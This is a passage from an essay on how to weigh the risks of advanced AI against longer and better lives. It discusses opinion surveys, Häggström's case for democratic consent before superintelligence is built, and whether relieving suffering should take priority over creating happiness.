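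Even so, a guarantee against ageing doesn't persuade everyone. In a survey of about 900 American adults reported by Futurism, 33% said they would take a pill to live for ever at their present age, 42% said they would not and the rest were unsure. The words "for ever" may have put off people who would accept living to 150. Wording can also increase support. A4LI (2025), a group that campaigns for longevity research, found 76% in favour of lifespans continuing to rise, but its question first credited medicine with past gains and then mentioned "improvements in good health".

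*Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports the most recent of these surveys, in which National Geographic questioned 1,000 adults. If a safe treatment added ten healthy years, a third would give up alcohol, 15% their favourite food and 9% their relationship, while nearly a fifth would give up nothing. It's hard to believe that so many people value a favourite food above ten healthy years. Perhaps they pictured losing the food immediately and gaining the years in old age. When asked about treatments that might cause cancer, 48% wanted trials to proceed only with extreme caution and 13% wanted them to proceed rapidly.

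These surveys support Bostrom's suspicion that many people who reject a very long life are picturing a long old age. They give much less support to any particular curve for the value of extra years, because people's answers depend heavily on the question.

### What people say about AI

Polls about AI show widespread unease. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for Control AI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI, 60% of British adults favoured a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, takes such polls as a sign of a silent majority for slowing down. In the United States, a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026 found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An AP-NORC poll the next month found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

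Neither kind of survey measures how much risk people would accept for longer or better lives. In the longevity surveys, the extra years carry no risk to anyone else, and the AI polls leave out what people might lose by slowing down. A woman who wants to live to 150 and thinks AI is moving too fast because she fears for her job could still accept a 5% risk of catastrophe for a cure for her daughter, while another woman who gave the same answers could accept no risk.

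A better survey would ask people to choose between an ordinary life and, say, a gamble with a 95% chance of 150 healthy years and a 5% chance that everyone dies this year. Researchers could vary the numbers and the date of the possible catastrophe to find where people change their minds. Häggström expects that most people would find even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse outrageous in exchange for living to 1,000, but he has not surveyed them.

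Economists derive figures like $10 million for the value of a life from real choices between money and the risk of death. If workers demand an extra $1,000 a year for a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they are valuing a life at $10 million. But those workers accept small risks to themselves and can resign, so their choices are weak evidence of how they would weigh a 10% risk to everybody they know.

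### Consent to a risk that everyone shares

Even a gamble that most people would accept raises the question of who may take it for them. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to open and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver is reckless, but he asks his passengers first. Häggström argues that AI companies are risking eight billion lives and have asked almost no one.

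In medicine, each patient can give or refuse informed consent. Häggström accepts that this rule can't simply be applied to technologies that affect everyone. Giving each person a veto would let one refusal block almost any large project, but without a veto some people will face the danger without having agreed to it. He therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In 2026 he called for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He thinks people are entitled to this even if the technology turns out to be safe, because it would transform work and society.

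Voters would also have to know which risk they were approving. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and has put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Any limit would have to cover the combined risk from all companies and all their later systems.

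Supporters of faster progress can reply that delay also kills people who have not consented. At today's rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait. If 60% of the world voted to wait, and deaths were spread evenly between the two sides, about 250 million of the dead would be people who had voted to go ahead. If 60% instead voted to launch at a 10% risk of death for everyone, the expected deaths among the 3.2 billion who voted against would be 320 million. Counting unwilling deaths alone therefore does not clearly favour either side.

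The reply is right that people will die because of waiting, and that a healthy majority should not choose it carelessly. But it doesn't show that waiting and launching are equivalent. A dying man has a strong claim to try an experimental drug, but no right to put it in the water supply, even if that is the only way he can get it. Launching a superintelligence that kills everyone would be killing people, whereas waiting would be failing to save those who die of old age. A vote to wait can also be reversed the following year, unlike a fatal launch.

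Majority consent has problems of its own. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and they have the most years to lose. Billions live under governments that would not let them vote freely. And a majority might approve a risk it has no right to impose on the rest. These are reasons to require more than a bare majority and to share the benefits with everyone who bears the danger, but they are poor reasons to leave the decision to a few companies. Häggström suspects that the people who run these companies keep developing AI partly because they think someone else will otherwise do it, or do it worse.

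### Whether ending suffering comes before creating happiness

Voters would also need to know what the risk was meant to achieve. Some philosophers think that relieving severe suffering could justify risks and sacrifices that making happy people happier could not. Karl Popper, who advised reformers to fight specific evils, held that suffering and happiness are not morally symmetrical, because a person in agony is calling for help and there is no similar call to make someone who is doing well happier.

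The most extreme version of this view, negative utilitarianism, counts only the reduction of suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that it would oblige a ruler who could kill everyone painlessly to do so, since the dead don't suffer. Most defenders of suffering-focused ethics today hold weaker views. Some give suffering extra weight, and others hold that the worst suffering, such as prolonged torture, outweighs any amount of happiness. They often ask whether you would accept a day of the worst possible torture in return for any number of blissful years, and many people would refuse.

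On the symmetric view, a given amount of happiness can make up for an equal amount of suffering. In a 2013 essay, Toby Ord argued that people accept such exchanges all the time, as when a walker puts up with sore feet for the view from a mountain. A theory that forbade them would leave people worse off by their own standards. Defenders of the symmetric view can also explain why people refuse torture even when offered pleasure in return. Animals evolved to feel very intense pain because a single injury can end their chances of having young, while no single meal does as much good. People may therefore be comparing the worst pain with much weaker pleasures. If engineers could create pleasures as strong as the worst pain, people might judge the exchange differently.

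This is a good explanation, but it relies on pleasures that nobody has felt. It also doesn't address the worry that the sufferer and the beneficiary are usually different people. A stranger's bliss does not compensate a child for being tortured in the way that the view compensates the walker for her own sore feet.

What we should use AI for first can depend on how much extra weight we give suffering. Suppose researchers could use it either to free a million people from severe pain, raising their welfare from −8 to 0, or to lift the moods of 100 million contented people from 6 to 7. If suffering and happiness count equally, the second project does 100 million units of good and the first only 8 million. Someone who gives suffering more than 12.5 times as much weight as happiness should choose the first project, and someone who thinks no amount of happiness outweighs severe pain should choose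 it however many contented people the second would help.

In practice, people who hold the two views will often agree on what to do first, because severe suffering can be cheap to relieve. A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* estimated in 2017 that more than 25 million people a year die with serious suffering from illness. It found that ending the world's shortage of morphine would cost about $145 million a year at the lowest prices. Both sides should want to end that shortage without waiting for AI, and should want AI used early to work on depression and chronic pain.

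Once most human misery had gone, someone with the symmetric view would turn to enhancement and to creating more happy lives, while someone focused on suffering would turn to farmed and wild animals and to making sure that nobody creates digital minds that suffer.

They would also worry about different failures. Suppose a launch carries a 10% risk of painless extinction and a 1% risk of a lasting world of misery. On the symmetric view, extinction would prevent all future happiness, so reducing the 10% is urgent. For someone who counts mainly suffering, the 1% matters far more, and a delay that halved it could be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction stayed the same. She would also see the prospect of greater happiness as a weak reason to take either risk. She could support the first half of Pearce's plan, the abolition of suffering, but would see little urgency in the gradients of bliss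 that follow.
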